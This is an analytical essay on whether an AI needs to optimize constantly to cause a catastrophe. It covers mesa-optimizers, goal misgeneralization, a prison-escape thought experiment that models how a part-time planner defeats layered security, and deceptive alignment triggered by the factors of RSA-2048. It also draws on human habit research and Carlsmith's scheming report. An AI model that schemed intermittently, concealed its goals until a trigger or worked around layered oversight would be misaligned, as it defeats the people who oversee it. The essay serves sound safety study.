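# Must an AI optimize all the time to cause a catastrophe?

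## What it means to optimize on some inputs and not others

In artificial intelligence (AI), an optimizer is a system that selects actions or plans because they score well by some objective. A route planner, for example, compares many routes and returns the quickest. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, feature an extreme optimizer, a capable system with one harmful goal that shapes everything it does. Few real systems or people are so single-minded, but that is reassuring only if a system must optimize all the time to do such harm.

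### Policies and inputs

A system's input is all the information it receives each time it acts. A thermostat's input is a temperature reading. A chatbot's input is the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the program has fetched. An AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, also receives the results of its earlier steps and any notes it has kept. The policy is the rule that maps each input to an action or to probabilities of actions. It is written π(a | x), the probability that the system takes action a when given input x. Programmers can write this rule by hand, but in most current systems a training process finds it by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until the outputs score well. The rule then stays fixed until someone trains the network again.

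If a system's policy is fixed, optimizing "some of the time" means optimizing "on some inputs." Suppose a system answers email by day and plans toward a harmful goal at night. Since its policy doesn't change, something in its input must differ, such as the clock reading, a line in its memory, or the last message it received. Let S be the set of inputs on which the system plans toward the goal. Then it is planning toward the goal at a given moment exactly when its input at that moment is in S. This also holds if the system chooses its actions randomly, because the random draw can be counted as part of the input.

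Memory complicates this distinction because a system acting on an input in S may leave behind a note, a file or a sent message that becomes part of later inputs. The results of its planning can then keep shaping what it does after the planning has stopped.

### Three senses of "optimizer"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition of an optimizer in common use. A system qualifies only if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and if it represents that function explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the designer did the searching and the cap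 does none.

Training searches over possible networks, and it can find one that also runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used to train it. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects.

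Hubinger defended the focus on mechanism in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that two networks can behave identically in training, one because it searches and the other because it follows rules of thumb, and then behave very differently in a situation new to both. Critics of the definition include Matthew Barnett, who objected in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that it leaves out human beings. Hubinger and colleagues also admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives, that is, for choices that fit one consistent set of preferences.

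A looser sense of optimizing doesn't depend on a system's internal workings. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. You treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. For example, someone can predict that a chess computer will leave a knight alone, because taking it would lose a rook, without knowing anything about the code. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system this method works on as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

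Behaviour is usually called "goal-directed" when the best way to predict it is to suppose that the system steers toward an outcome. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He guessed that it ran mostly on rules of thumb and had no very coherent internal objective, yet its play clearly fits the aim of winning. A goal-directed agent also need not be fully consistent. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* does not even assume that the agent has an ordering of preferences.

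The drawback of ascribing goals this loosely is that almost anything can be said to have one. Dennett applied the intentional stance to thermostats and lightning, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap can always be described as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Ascribing a goal to a system is informative only when it predicts more than a list of the system's past behaviour would, especially in situations nobody has yet observed.

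People also call something a powerful optimizer because of what it does to the world. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) starts from a measure proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. The target is very small if, for example, only one possible outcome in a million would serve the objective as well as the actual one. An earthquake has a huge effect but hits no target in this sense. A heat-seeking missile does, though Demski suspects that it steers by fixed formulae without comparing alternatives. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) similarly defines an optimizing system without requiring it to search. The definition covers any physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target states, from many starting points and despite disturbances.

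A system can optimize in one sense without optimizing in another. A chess program searches through enormous numbers of moves but changes nothing beyond the board, and a planner with a badly mistaken picture of the world can search hard and achieve nothing. Since a catastrophe is an event in the world, the danger lies in large, directed effects. *Defining optimization*, which outlines the problem of finding a formal definition, likewise traces the danger of powerful AI to its ability to strongly optimize its surroundings. Internal search and goal-directed behaviour matter because they can produce such effects. A system may therefore have a different S under each sense. For example, it may search on many inputs, behave as if it had a goal on others, and have large effects on very few.

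### Rohin Shah's three levels of worry

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, classified the possible dangers in a comment under Barnett's post. He started with malign generalization, in which a trained system behaves so badly in new situations that complete failure would have been preferable. For example, a driverless lorry generalizes malignly if it accelerates smoothly down the wrong side of the road, whereas a lorry that stalls has only failed.

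Shah's most general worry is that a system might generalize malignly in any way, with or without a goal. A narrower worry covers systems that generalize malignly in a way that makes sense to call goal-directed, in Dennett's sense, with a goal that differs from the one used to select them in training. The narrowest covers systems that contain an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function (a numerical score for outcomes).

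The goal-directed cases in the middle are the ones that worry Shah. He thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about explicit search, and he would rather they erred toward the most general level. One of the paper's authors replied in the same thread that they normally used "mesa-optimizer" to mean the middle case too, though its strict definition involves search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* goes further, claiming that the most useful definition of the term does not require explicit search. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a later published account close to the middle level, describes how a system may pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one.

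The choice of level affects how people respond to the danger. Barnett worried that researchers would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, to look for an explicit objective in a network that has none. The middle level also better suits a system that pursues a goal on some inputs and acts out of habit on the rest. A utility function for the whole system suggests that everything it does serves one aim.

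### Two claims, and what counts as enough

The stronger of two claims is that a system can cause a catastrophe only if it optimizes for a harmful goal on every input, while the weaker is that it needs to do so only on enough inputs. A commenter under Barnett's post considered whether optimization for a misaligned goal must explain "100%" of the system's behaviour, and favoured the view that it is worth worrying about if it explains "any non-infinitesimal subset".

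Both claims state a requirement for catastrophe, but a system that meets it won't necessarily do harm. The system would also need the competence and access to do so. Even the weaker claim's requirement may not be necessary, if a system with no goal at all can cause a catastrophe, as Shah's most general level allows.

"Non-infinitesimal" is a weak threshold, and "enough" can be read in at least three ways, which can give very different answers for the same system. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes on each of ninety-nine tasks and a week on one other task, planning toward a harmful goal. It optimizes for that goal on 1% of its tasks but for about 91% of its working time.

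The share of inputs is also ambiguous, because it depends on which inputs arrive. For example, a policy might turn harmful on any input dated after 2030. The share of arriving inputs on which it is harmful would be zero until the end of 2030 and 100% afterwards, even though the policy hadn't changed. A share measured in a laboratory applies to the laboratory's mix of inputs, which may be very different from the mix that users send.

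Some harms depend on how many times a system plans harmfully, and hardly at all on the share of inputs on which it does so. If a system plans harmfully on one input in ten thousand and receives twenty a day, that happens about once in five hundred days. At ten million inputs a day, it happens a thousand times a day. How many times is too many depends on how much harm the system can do each time. Hubinger argued on AXRP that the real problem is an action so bad that nobody can recover from it, because the usual remedy, noticing a mistake and retraining or shutting down the system, comes too late. Even one such action is too many. A harm that needs many small contributions would happen only if the separate occasions added up.

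### Two ways of being partial

A partial optimizer can have a goal that is active only in some situations. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* argues that any feasible intelligent system will be a partial optimizer, because optimizing every output would take too much computation. Such a system plans some of the time and otherwise follows learned rules of thumb. Its plans also tend to be local, just as a person can plan a trip from London to Edinburgh without having an objective that governs their whole life.

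Alternatively, a system may pursue its goal all the time but consider only some ways of achieving it. A chess program tries to win on every move, but it searches only legal moves, so it never considers bribing its opponent. To assess the risk, we need to know which situations activate an intermittent goal or, if the goal is constant, what could lead the system to consider more options, such as a new tool or access to a new network.

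Some systems could appear to optimize on only some inputs while optimizing on all of them. On AXRP, Hubinger retold an example from the researcher Paul Christiano about RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes and that nobody had factored at the time. A system with a harmful goal might behave well until the two factors appeared in its input, since no tester could have supplied them during training. The goal would govern its behaviour on every input, because behaving well is how the system gets through training unaltered. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. To an observer, the goal would seem to switch on only when the factors appeared. Good behaviour on most inputs is therefore weak evidence that a system optimizes only part of the time.

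### Why the stronger claim matters

If the stronger claim were true, a catastrophe would require harmful optimization on every input, so a single input on which the system did something else would rule the catastrophe out. Safety would then be easy to demonstrate, because there is plenty of evidence that AI systems are inconsistent. Researchers have measured error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

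Under the weaker claim, the same evidence shows only that S excludes some inputs. We learn little from it about how large S is, how often its inputs arrive, or how capable the system is when they do. Inconsistency can still protect people in a narrower way, by interrupting a harmful plan before it is finished. Suppose a plan takes fifty steps, and at each step the system has a 90% chance of keeping to it, independently of the other steps. The system would finish the plan about once in two hundred attempts. That protection is weaker if the plan is short, if the system can resume where it stopped, or if it gets many attempts.

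## Three prisoners, one of whom plans his escape for an hour a day

Researchers usually give humans as the model case of a mesa-optimizer, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes and people ended up wanting other things. Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, posted in December 2019, argues that people seldom meet the strict definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because most human optimization is implicit. He thought that a brain making a decision compares three or four alternatives at most, and that rules of thumb have mostly settled the decision before the comparison starts. He would call it explicit optimization if someone listed their possible actions in a spreadsheet, wrote a cost beside each and chose the action with the lowest, but not if they were walking around, looking for food, talking to people or doing a job.

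In the comments he argued that human beings are dangerous but are not mesa-optimizers, so a system can generalize malignly without being a mesa-optimizer. But people might live mostly by habit and still be dangerous mostly because of the little planning they do. Commenters gave the examples of the 11 September attackers and a person trying to get out of debt. One of them asked whether it matters for safety if a system optimizes explicitly all the time or only sometimes. Barnett replied that so little of human optimization is explicit that a utility function describes people poorly. The commenter responded with a story about a prison.

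### Alice, Bob and Carol

In the story, you are an architect designing a prison for three people. Alice is obsessed with escaping. She eats, sleeps, works and socializes only as much as helps her get out, and she spends every free moment thinking up ways to escape. Carol has no plan to escape. She would walk through an open door if she came across one, but she spends her days reading library books, working and talking to other prisoners.

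Bob lives like Carol for twenty-three hours a day and works on his escape for one. He spends about half of that hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds as chances arise through the day, and the other half sitting quietly in his cell before bed, thinking hard about how to break out.

The commenter thought Bob was psychologically more like Carol, because the two of them do the same sorts of things for the same reasons for 96% of the day, while Alice is almost a cartoon. But for the prison's security, the commenter thought Bob was more like Alice, because both are very likely to break out and Carol isn't. Alice will come up with a good plan sooner than Bob will, but the commenter considered that only a difference of degree.

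### Why five layers of security hold Carol but not Bob

The commenter supposed that the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. They might be a cell door, a corridor gate, a camera, a guard post and an outer wall. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail when she comes upon them. If the layers fail independently, the chance of that is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Hence the commenter's figure of 99.999% certainty that Carol stays inside. Strictly, it applies to a single try. If she tested all five layers every day for thirty years, she would have roughly a one in ten chance of getting out at some point.

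This multiplication doesn't give a planner's chances, because a planner doesn't meet the layers at random. Suppose that a million different combinations of circumstances, such as the hour, the weather and the staffing, can arise in the prison, and that each layer fails in a tenth of them. If the failures are scattered independently, all five layers fail together in about ten of the million. Carol would have to come across one of those ten by chance, while Bob only has to work out what one of them is and then wait for it or bring it about.

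Planning also lets Bob deal with the layers one at a time. Suppose he can safely test ways past a single layer, one way in ten works, and he remembers which ones do. He will need about ten tries per layer on average, or fifty for all five, whereas someone relying on luck to get past all five at once would need about 100,000. A sixth layer would make Carol's escape ten times less likely but add only about ten tries to Bob's work.

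All this assumes the prison has a flaw to find. The commenter simply asserted that Alice or Bob "will engineer a situation where all 5 layers break at once". In a well-designed prison there may be no such situation. For example, a power cut that opens the gates might also send every guard to the outer wall, so the gates and the guards never fail together. Neither Alice nor Bob could then escape, however long they planned, and they would be equally harmless. The story therefore supports the claim that Alice and Bob pose similar risks better than it supports the claim that those risks are very high.

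### How much later Bob escapes

If an escape takes *H* hours of thought and a prisoner spends *p* hours a day on it, the prisoner is ready after *H*/*p* days. Suppose the escape takes 100 hours, and Alice spends ten hours a day on it while Bob spends one. Alice is ready in 10 days and Bob in 100. Planning time grows linearly with the difficulty of the escape, so Bob would still take ten times as long as Alice if the escape were harder. His delay hardly matters to an architect who must hold both prisoners for twenty years.

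Bob may be less than ten times slower, because an escape requires some waiting. If both must first watch the guards' rota for 30 days, Alice is ready after 40 days and Bob after 130, about three times as long. But if only the half hour in his cell counts as thought, Bob needs 200 days without the wait.

The delay stays linear only under certain conditions, which the commenter didn't spell out. With the same 100-hour escape, fairly small changes to the story can stop Bob altogether while barely slowing Alice:

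| Change to the story | Alice is ready after | Bob is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 days | 100 days |
| Each prisoner loses 20 minutes a day picking up the thread | about 10 days | 150 days |
| Each prisoner forgets 5% of their progress every night | about 14 days | never |
| The guards' improvements add an hour of necessary thought each day | about 11 days | never |
| Both prisoners are due for release after 60 days | 10 days | too late |

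Memory makes the largest difference. If Bob forgot everything overnight, he could use only plans that take an hour or less to devise, even after twenty years. Partial forgetting can stop him too. If he loses 5% of his progress each night, he levels off at twenty hours' worth of thought, because each night's forgetting then cancels the hour he has just put in. Alice would level off at two hundred hours' worth, so she would still reach the hundred she needs. In this case the difference between them is one of kind, contrary to what the commenter claimed. An AI system that starts every conversation with no record of the earlier ones is like the Bob who forgets everything, unless it can leave itself notes to read later.

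If the guards keep fixing weaknesses, and each day's fixes add *g* hours to the thought an escape requires, the planning Bob has left shrinks by only *p* − *g* hours a day. If the fixes add half an hour a day, he needs 200 days instead of 100, and if they add an hour, he never escapes. The guards would have to add ten hours a day to stop Alice, so a prison that improves at a modest, steady pace can be safe from Bob but not from her.

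A deadline is a simpler obstacle. Bob fails if the prison releases him or transfers him elsewhere before he is ready to escape, as an AI system might if its developer replaced it partway through a long plan.

Bob must also think as productively in his one hour as Alice does in each of her ten. If each of them spends twenty minutes a day remembering where they had got to, Bob loses a third of his working time and Alice loses only a thirtieth of hers. Some problems may need several hours of unbroken concentration, which Bob never has. If the escape is beyond his ability, extra hours won't help.

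Finally, Bob must not work against his plan during the other twenty-three hours. In the story he doesn't, since even Carol would leave through an open door, and Bob presumably would too at any time of day. But if he felt loyal to the prison every morning and told the guards what he had worked out the night before, he would never escape, and the prison might become more secure because the guards would learn about its flaws. An AI system that schemes in some situations and reports honestly in others might expose itself in the same way, provided that it can see the records of its scheming when it is being honest.

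### How small a share of behaviour is enough

The commenter used the prison story to argue that we need only ask whether optimization for a misaligned goal correctly explains some "non-infinitesimal" part of a system's behaviour. An infinitesimal is smaller than every ordinary positive number, so on a literal reading any share above zero is enough. Bob would meet this test if he planned for one second a day, even though 100 hours of planning would then take him nearly a thousand years.

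The planning-time model gives a more useful threshold. If Bob has *D* days, he gets out in time only if

*p* ≥ *H*/*D* + *g*.

If the escape takes 100 hours to plan, the sentence is ten years and the guards never improve, he needs just under two minutes a day, or about 0.1% of his time. If the guards improve enough each day to add half an hour to the planning, he needs about 32 minutes a day. The commenter was right that a very small share of time can be enough, but the share needed depends on how hard the task is, how long the planner has and how quickly the defences improve.

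The word "correctly" also matters in the commenter's test. Anyone who can choose which behaviour to count could pick out the minutes when Carol happens to be walking toward the gate and say she is optimizing for being near the exit, but that description wouldn't predict what she does next. Bob does compare plans in his cell by whether they would get him out, so if he notices a broken camera, the guards can expect him to look for a way to use it.

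### Whether the definition affects the remedy

Rohin Shah replied that he didn't think the commenter and Barnett disagreed. He saw the danger as a system whose capabilities might carry over to new situations when its goal, in Dennett's sense, does not. Bob could be dangerous in this way even if the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't cover everything he does. Shah strongly agreed with Barnett's post, but his agreement wasn't independent support, because Barnett wrote the post right after talking with him.

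Shah still thought the definition important, because people design remedies to fit it. Researchers who expect a dangerous system to contain an explicit objective may build interpretability tools to find it in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They would then check that the objective is the one they want, but Shah doubted that this approach would work on Bob.

Barnett's worry about such tools fits his view of human beings. He would call an objective explicit only if someone could extract it easily, and he predicted that extracting any consistent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. He also imagined someone trying to keep human beings faithful to the "goal" of genetic fitness. That person would soon go wrong if they modelled people as maximizers of some quantity, because the model leaves out how people make decisions.

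Others in the discussion saw reasons to keep some of the theory. One participant believed, but wasn't certain, that all the models most worth worrying about search internally, at least as much as people do. If so, researchers might be able to separate a network into parts and examine the search on its own. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. But he wanted to keep the paper's claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to train it. He argued that talking only about malign generalization is too limiting, because the term doesn't mention goals and he expected a solution to depend on how agents work inside. In a separate exchange with Mikulik, Hubinger said that humans probably count under the strict definition, but are "fairly non-central" examples.

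A tool for finding objectives will be of little use if training rarely produces networks that search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that current training, which usually adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, doesn't favour such networks. Networks today have far more weights than they need, so they are under no pressure to replace a large stock of learned rules with a compact search procedure. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth responded with further arguments that training will favour search, including that some rules of thumb are useful across many different problems.

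Even if a network does search, a tool could miss a system like Bob, depending on what the tool examines. Bob comes close to meeting the strict definition during his half hour of planning in the cell. A network's weights are the same whether or not it is planning, so a tool that could read them might find the mechanism for planning an escape while it was idle. But a tool that looked for one objective behind everything Bob does might find only his ordinary interests, or nothing. Researchers who studied the network only while it handled ordinary inputs could also miss the planning. A guard who checked on Bob at random moments would need seventeen visits for a better than even chance of arriving while he was working on his escape, and might not recognize the planning if Bob was just sitting quietly in his cell.

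## Human beings, who pursue goals only part of the time

Bob, who plans for one hour a day, is a made-up example, but psychologists and economists have measured how consistently real people pursue their goals. Some have measured how much people do out of habit. Others have tested how far ahead people think when they choose, or whether their choices contradict each other. None of them directly measured the percentage of the day a person spends optimizing, so their results need some interpretation before we can apply them to someone like Bob.

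### How much of daily life is habit

Psychologists define a habit as a learned link between a setting and an action, strong enough that the setting prompts the action with little thought. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they had done the same thing in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. In the first study, 70 students recorded one activity an hour for a day. In the second, 209 students kept records for two days and could list several activities at once.

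Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of the activities in the first study and 43% in the second. Two raters judged whether the students had been thinking about what they were doing. In the first study, the students' thoughts matched 40% of their habits and 70% of their other activities. In the second, the figures were 44% and 60%. The raters were fairly generous about what counted as a match, and would have included a student who was eating while thinking that she ought to eat more healthily.

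Students' days may be unusually repetitive, but *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) gives a figure of about 45% for diary studies that also included people from the wider community. The definition of habit is a bigger problem, because it includes a student who revises for an exam at the same library desk every day, though she may be planning hard the whole time.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) distinguished two roles of habit that earlier studies had combined. Habit can start an action, as when someone sits down on the sofa and picks up the remote control. It can also carry out an action that started with a decision, as when someone chooses a restaurant with care and then drives there without thinking about changing gear. The researchers prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what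 they were doing. Habit had started 65% of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88% of them. The rise from 43% to 65% doesn't show that people have become more habitual since 2002, because Rebar and colleagues asked about habit directly instead of inferring it from repetition.

The participants also said that 76% of their behaviours were in line with their intentions. Since 65% were started by habit, at least 41% must have been both habitual and intended. A person can therefore pursue a goal through habit. Someone who decides to save money can set up a weekly routine of cheap meals and stop thinking about it, and the routine will keep saving them money. Similarly, a person could spend an hour planning something harmful and then leave much of the work to habits formed for the purpose.

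All these figures rely on self-reports. Hagger, Rebar and colleagues (2014), in *The Subjective Experience of Habit Captured by Self-Report Indexes*, warned that people's experience of their habits may not measure those habits accurately. People may underestimate habit more often than they overestimate it. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied 809 adults who had a chance to help someone and 112 college students who drank coffee. In both groups, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as moods and other inner states did, but people tended to overlook habit when explaining their behaviour.

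### A game that separates planning from habit

Researchers can avoid self-reports by setting a task in which planning and habit lead to different choices. The best-known example is the two-step task. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 people as they did this task. Each person played 201 rounds.

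A round begins with a choice between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time, and for right the odds are reversed. These odds stay the same throughout the game. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the player picks one, which either wins money or doesn't. The chance of winning is different for each of these four symbols and drifts slowly during the game, so players have to keep learning.

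Suppose a player chooses left, lands on yellow against the odds, and wins. Habit tells her to choose left again, because left ended in a win. But if she thinks ahead, she will see that the win is good news about yellow, and that right is the better way to get there. If the win makes yellow seem worth ten cents more than before, the value of left rises by three cents and the value of right by seven. The two strategies disagree after any round that took the less likely route:

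| Last round | Habit favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | same symbol | same symbol |
| Unlikely route, win | same symbol | other symbol |
| Usual route, no win | other symbol | other symbol |
| Unlikely route, no win | other symbol | same symbol |

The players used both habit and planning. On average they were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on the route, as planning predicts. Fourteen of the 17 players showed the effect of winning, ten showed the effect of planning, and seven showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two strategies, the median player's weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

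The model assumes that each player blends the two strategies in the same proportions on every choice, so the second figure does not mean that people planned on 39% of the rounds. A person whose planning slightly influenced every decision might score about the same as a person who planned fully on some rounds and not at all on others, but only the second would be like Bob, who pursues his goal only part of the time.

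The players also had little reason to plan. According to the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), a player who plans in this task does no better than one who relies on habit. Researchers have since built a version in which planning earns more, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) used data from both versions. The original result shows that people mix planning with habit even in a short game with simple rules, but it is weak evidence of how much they would plan if their freedom depended on it.

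### Choices that contradict each other

Economists have a stricter idea of consistency. They call a person's choices consistent if all of them maximize the same utility function, whatever that function rewards. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested for this consistency in 1,182 adults from a panel chosen to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands.

Each person made 25 choices on a computer, each time dividing points between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out, with equal odds for each. The screen showed a line of possible divisions, and on some lines gaining a point in one account meant giving up more than one point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account.

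Such choices can contradict each other. Suppose the accounts are blue and red, and someone has 100 tokens to spend in each of two rounds. In the first round, a blue point costs one token and a red point costs two, and she buys 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round, the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round, she could have bought the second bundle for 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 tokens but spent all 100 on the first, so she apparently prefers the first. In the second round, she could have bought the first bundle for 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 tokens but spent all 100 on the second, so she apparently prefers the second. No utility function that favours having more points fits both choices.

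The efficiency index measures how serious the contradiction is. Suppose we shrink the budget we use to judge what else she could have afforded in each round. With 90 tokens, she could still have bought the other bundle each time and had tokens left over, so the contradiction remains. At 80 tokens it disappears, because neither bundle costs less than the budget. Her index is therefore 0.8. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1, and a lower score means that economists must ignore larger differences in cost to make the choices consistent.

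Choi and colleagues found that consistency scores varied markedly, both between social groups and within them. On average, people with more income or education were more consistent, and the young were more consistent than the old. Among people who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after the researchers controlled for income, education, occupation and other differences. This correlation doesn't prove that consistent choosing makes people richer. If it does, consistency helps people get what they want, but less consistent people are still quite able to run a household.

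A high score doesn't prove that someone thought much either. The index measures whether choices fit one set of preferences, so someone who always put the same number of points into each account would score a perfect 1 without comparing any alternatives. A person who tried to make as much money as possible in every round can still get a low score because of slips of the mouse or mistakes in arithmetic.

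### Three years of Sundays

None of these studies followed anyone through a long project. For that we have to turn to individual cases, and a well-known one comes from mathematics. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

E. T. Bell, a mathematician who wrote popular histories of the field, said he once asked Cole how long the work had taken, and that Cole replied "three years of Sundays."

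Anyone can verify Cole's factors by multiplying them, but the claim that he spent his Sundays finding them is much less certain. Bell dated the conversation to 1911 but published it in 1951, twenty-five years after Cole's death, and he had a reputation for embellishing his stories. Bell could have asked Cole, since he studied at Columbia University while Cole taught there. But he is the only source for the remark, and Cole may have been joking.

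If it is true, Cole worked on the problem for about 156 days spread over three years, or roughly 1,250 hours at eight hours a day. Someone who worked on it every day would have finished in five months, so working part-time made Cole take seven times as long but didn't stop him from succeeding. He also needed skill. Any factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 134, and there are about 1.4 million such candidates up to the smaller factor. Trying them all at one a minute would take about 24,000 hours, so he had to find ways to rule most of them out.

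The task also suited someone who worked one day a week. The number didn't change between Sundays, Cole could keep his results on paper, and he had no deadline that we know of. Bob's guards might fix a weakness before Bob came back to it. We also hear about Cole because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who spent their Sundays on a problem and failed to solve it.

### Dangerous people who did not plan

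The discussion under Barnett's post soon turned to people who had done great harm. One commenter thought the 11 September attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on an explicit objective. He asked Barnett for examples of people who had been highly dangerous without doing this kind of search.

Barnett didn't offer one. He conceded that terrorist organizations might do a lot of explicit deliberation, but said he had been describing more typical human action. The commenter had also asked for a realistic case in which an AI system generalizes malignly without being a mesa-optimizer. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this point adequately, and said there was about a 50% chance that he would write a post with detailed examples.

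The two of them were describing different parts of the attackers' lives. The attackers presumably spent most of their waking hours eating, talking and travelling, much like anyone else, and Barnett may be right that little of this was explicit optimization. But those hours weren't what made them dangerous. The example of dangerous humans therefore supports the conclusion that a system can be dangerous without optimizing most of the time, which is more modest than the conclusion Barnett drew.

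People can do harm without a plan. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel may kill several strangers, but the harm depends on what she happens to be controlling, and it usually ends when the car stops. The September 11 attackers, by contrast, found a way to turn airliners into weapons, which no habit would have led them to do.

### Pseudo-agents and mixed minds

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) uses the term "pseudo-agents" for things that push toward a goal without being fully consistent about it. A perfect utility maximizer would always do whatever best served its utility function, given its beliefs. That would take too much computation for any physical system, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

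Grace imagines a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A slightly more agentic system might also open and close the windows. Much further along, a system would look for every worthwhile chance to keep the room at 68 degrees, even if that meant paying for research or building a mining empire. She thinks people may not be very far along this spectrum but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

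That remark supports the claim that part-time optimizers can be dangerous, but Grace introduced pseudo-agents to cast doubt on the usual case for AI risk. Many versions of that case rely on the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seize resources, since resources help with almost everything. A pseudo-agent may tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace has goals, such as finding good romance, but spends very little time trying to take over the universe. Taking it over would be so hard and require so many resources that it isn't worth considering for nearly all human goals.

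Her objection works best when a system's goal is harmless in itself. Such a system becomes dangerous only if it reasons through many steps from its goal to seizing power, and a pseudo-agent might never finish that reasoning. A system with a harmful goal, like the attackers', can do harm without any such reasoning. Grace also points out that how much goal-directedness a disaster requires is an empirical question. Human history can't fully answer it, but it suggests that a disaster requires far less than perfect consistency.

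Joe Carlsmith's report on deceptive AI, *Scheming AIs*, describes the human mind in similar terms. People can usually work out how to do a task they have never done before, and often do a decent job the first time. They therefore have a general ability to reason from ends to means, which they can apply to almost any goal. But Carlsmith thinks much of what they do comes from impulses and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger. For example, you may not want a biscuit until you walk past the jar, and then take one without thinking.

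Carlsmith calls this kind of mixture "messy" goal-directedness. In the "clean" kind, a system's goal would be separate from the machinery that pursues it, so changing the goal would redirect everything else. Brain scans by Daw and colleagues fit the messy kind. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region neuroscientists associate with learning from reward, to reflect habit alone. It also reflected planning, roughly in proportion to how much each person's choices reflected planning.

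People can be effective without reasoning explicitly about their goals all the time. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb and often beats a colleague who reasons about every trade. The same rules would fail in another market. A person who saves effort by using rules of thumb in familiar conditions and reasons explicitly in new ones may get more done than someone who reasons all the time, provided that they recognize when the rules no longer apply.

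A mind that mixes goals with habits may still be worse at pursuing a goal that conflicts with those habits. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, while the other hates cruelty to animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities. The second would probably handle the animals more gently and work more slowly, however hard he tried, because his compassion affects how he does the job. An AI system with a harmful goal and many helpful habits might pursue that goal clumsily for the same reason. Carlsmith suggests that scheming could require a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, since a schemer must be ready to drop its good behaviour when the time comes. But he thinks this problem can be overcome, and he notes that spies manage to work for governments they despise.

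### Power that comes from other people

A more basic reason to doubt that human beings are a good model for a dangerous AI is that most of a person's power comes from other people. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an ordinary American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American can do more because he has inherited what many people worked out before him and can call on the cooperation of strangers through banks, shops and the internet, not because he is cleverer or more single-minded.

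If she is right, the comparison between people and AI proves less than it appears to. Humanity dominates the planet even though human beings plan only part of the time, but an isolated person who planned for an hour a day would not dominate anything. Even Cole had help, because the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, so Cole knew that there were factors to find.

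The objection affects what an AI system would need more than how consistently it would need to pursue goals. To have the power of a modern person, the system would need access to what people know and some standing in society, such as money, a job or people who listen to it. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. But people could refuse to grant a system standing, leaving it able to read the internet but without an account, an income or the right to act for anyone.

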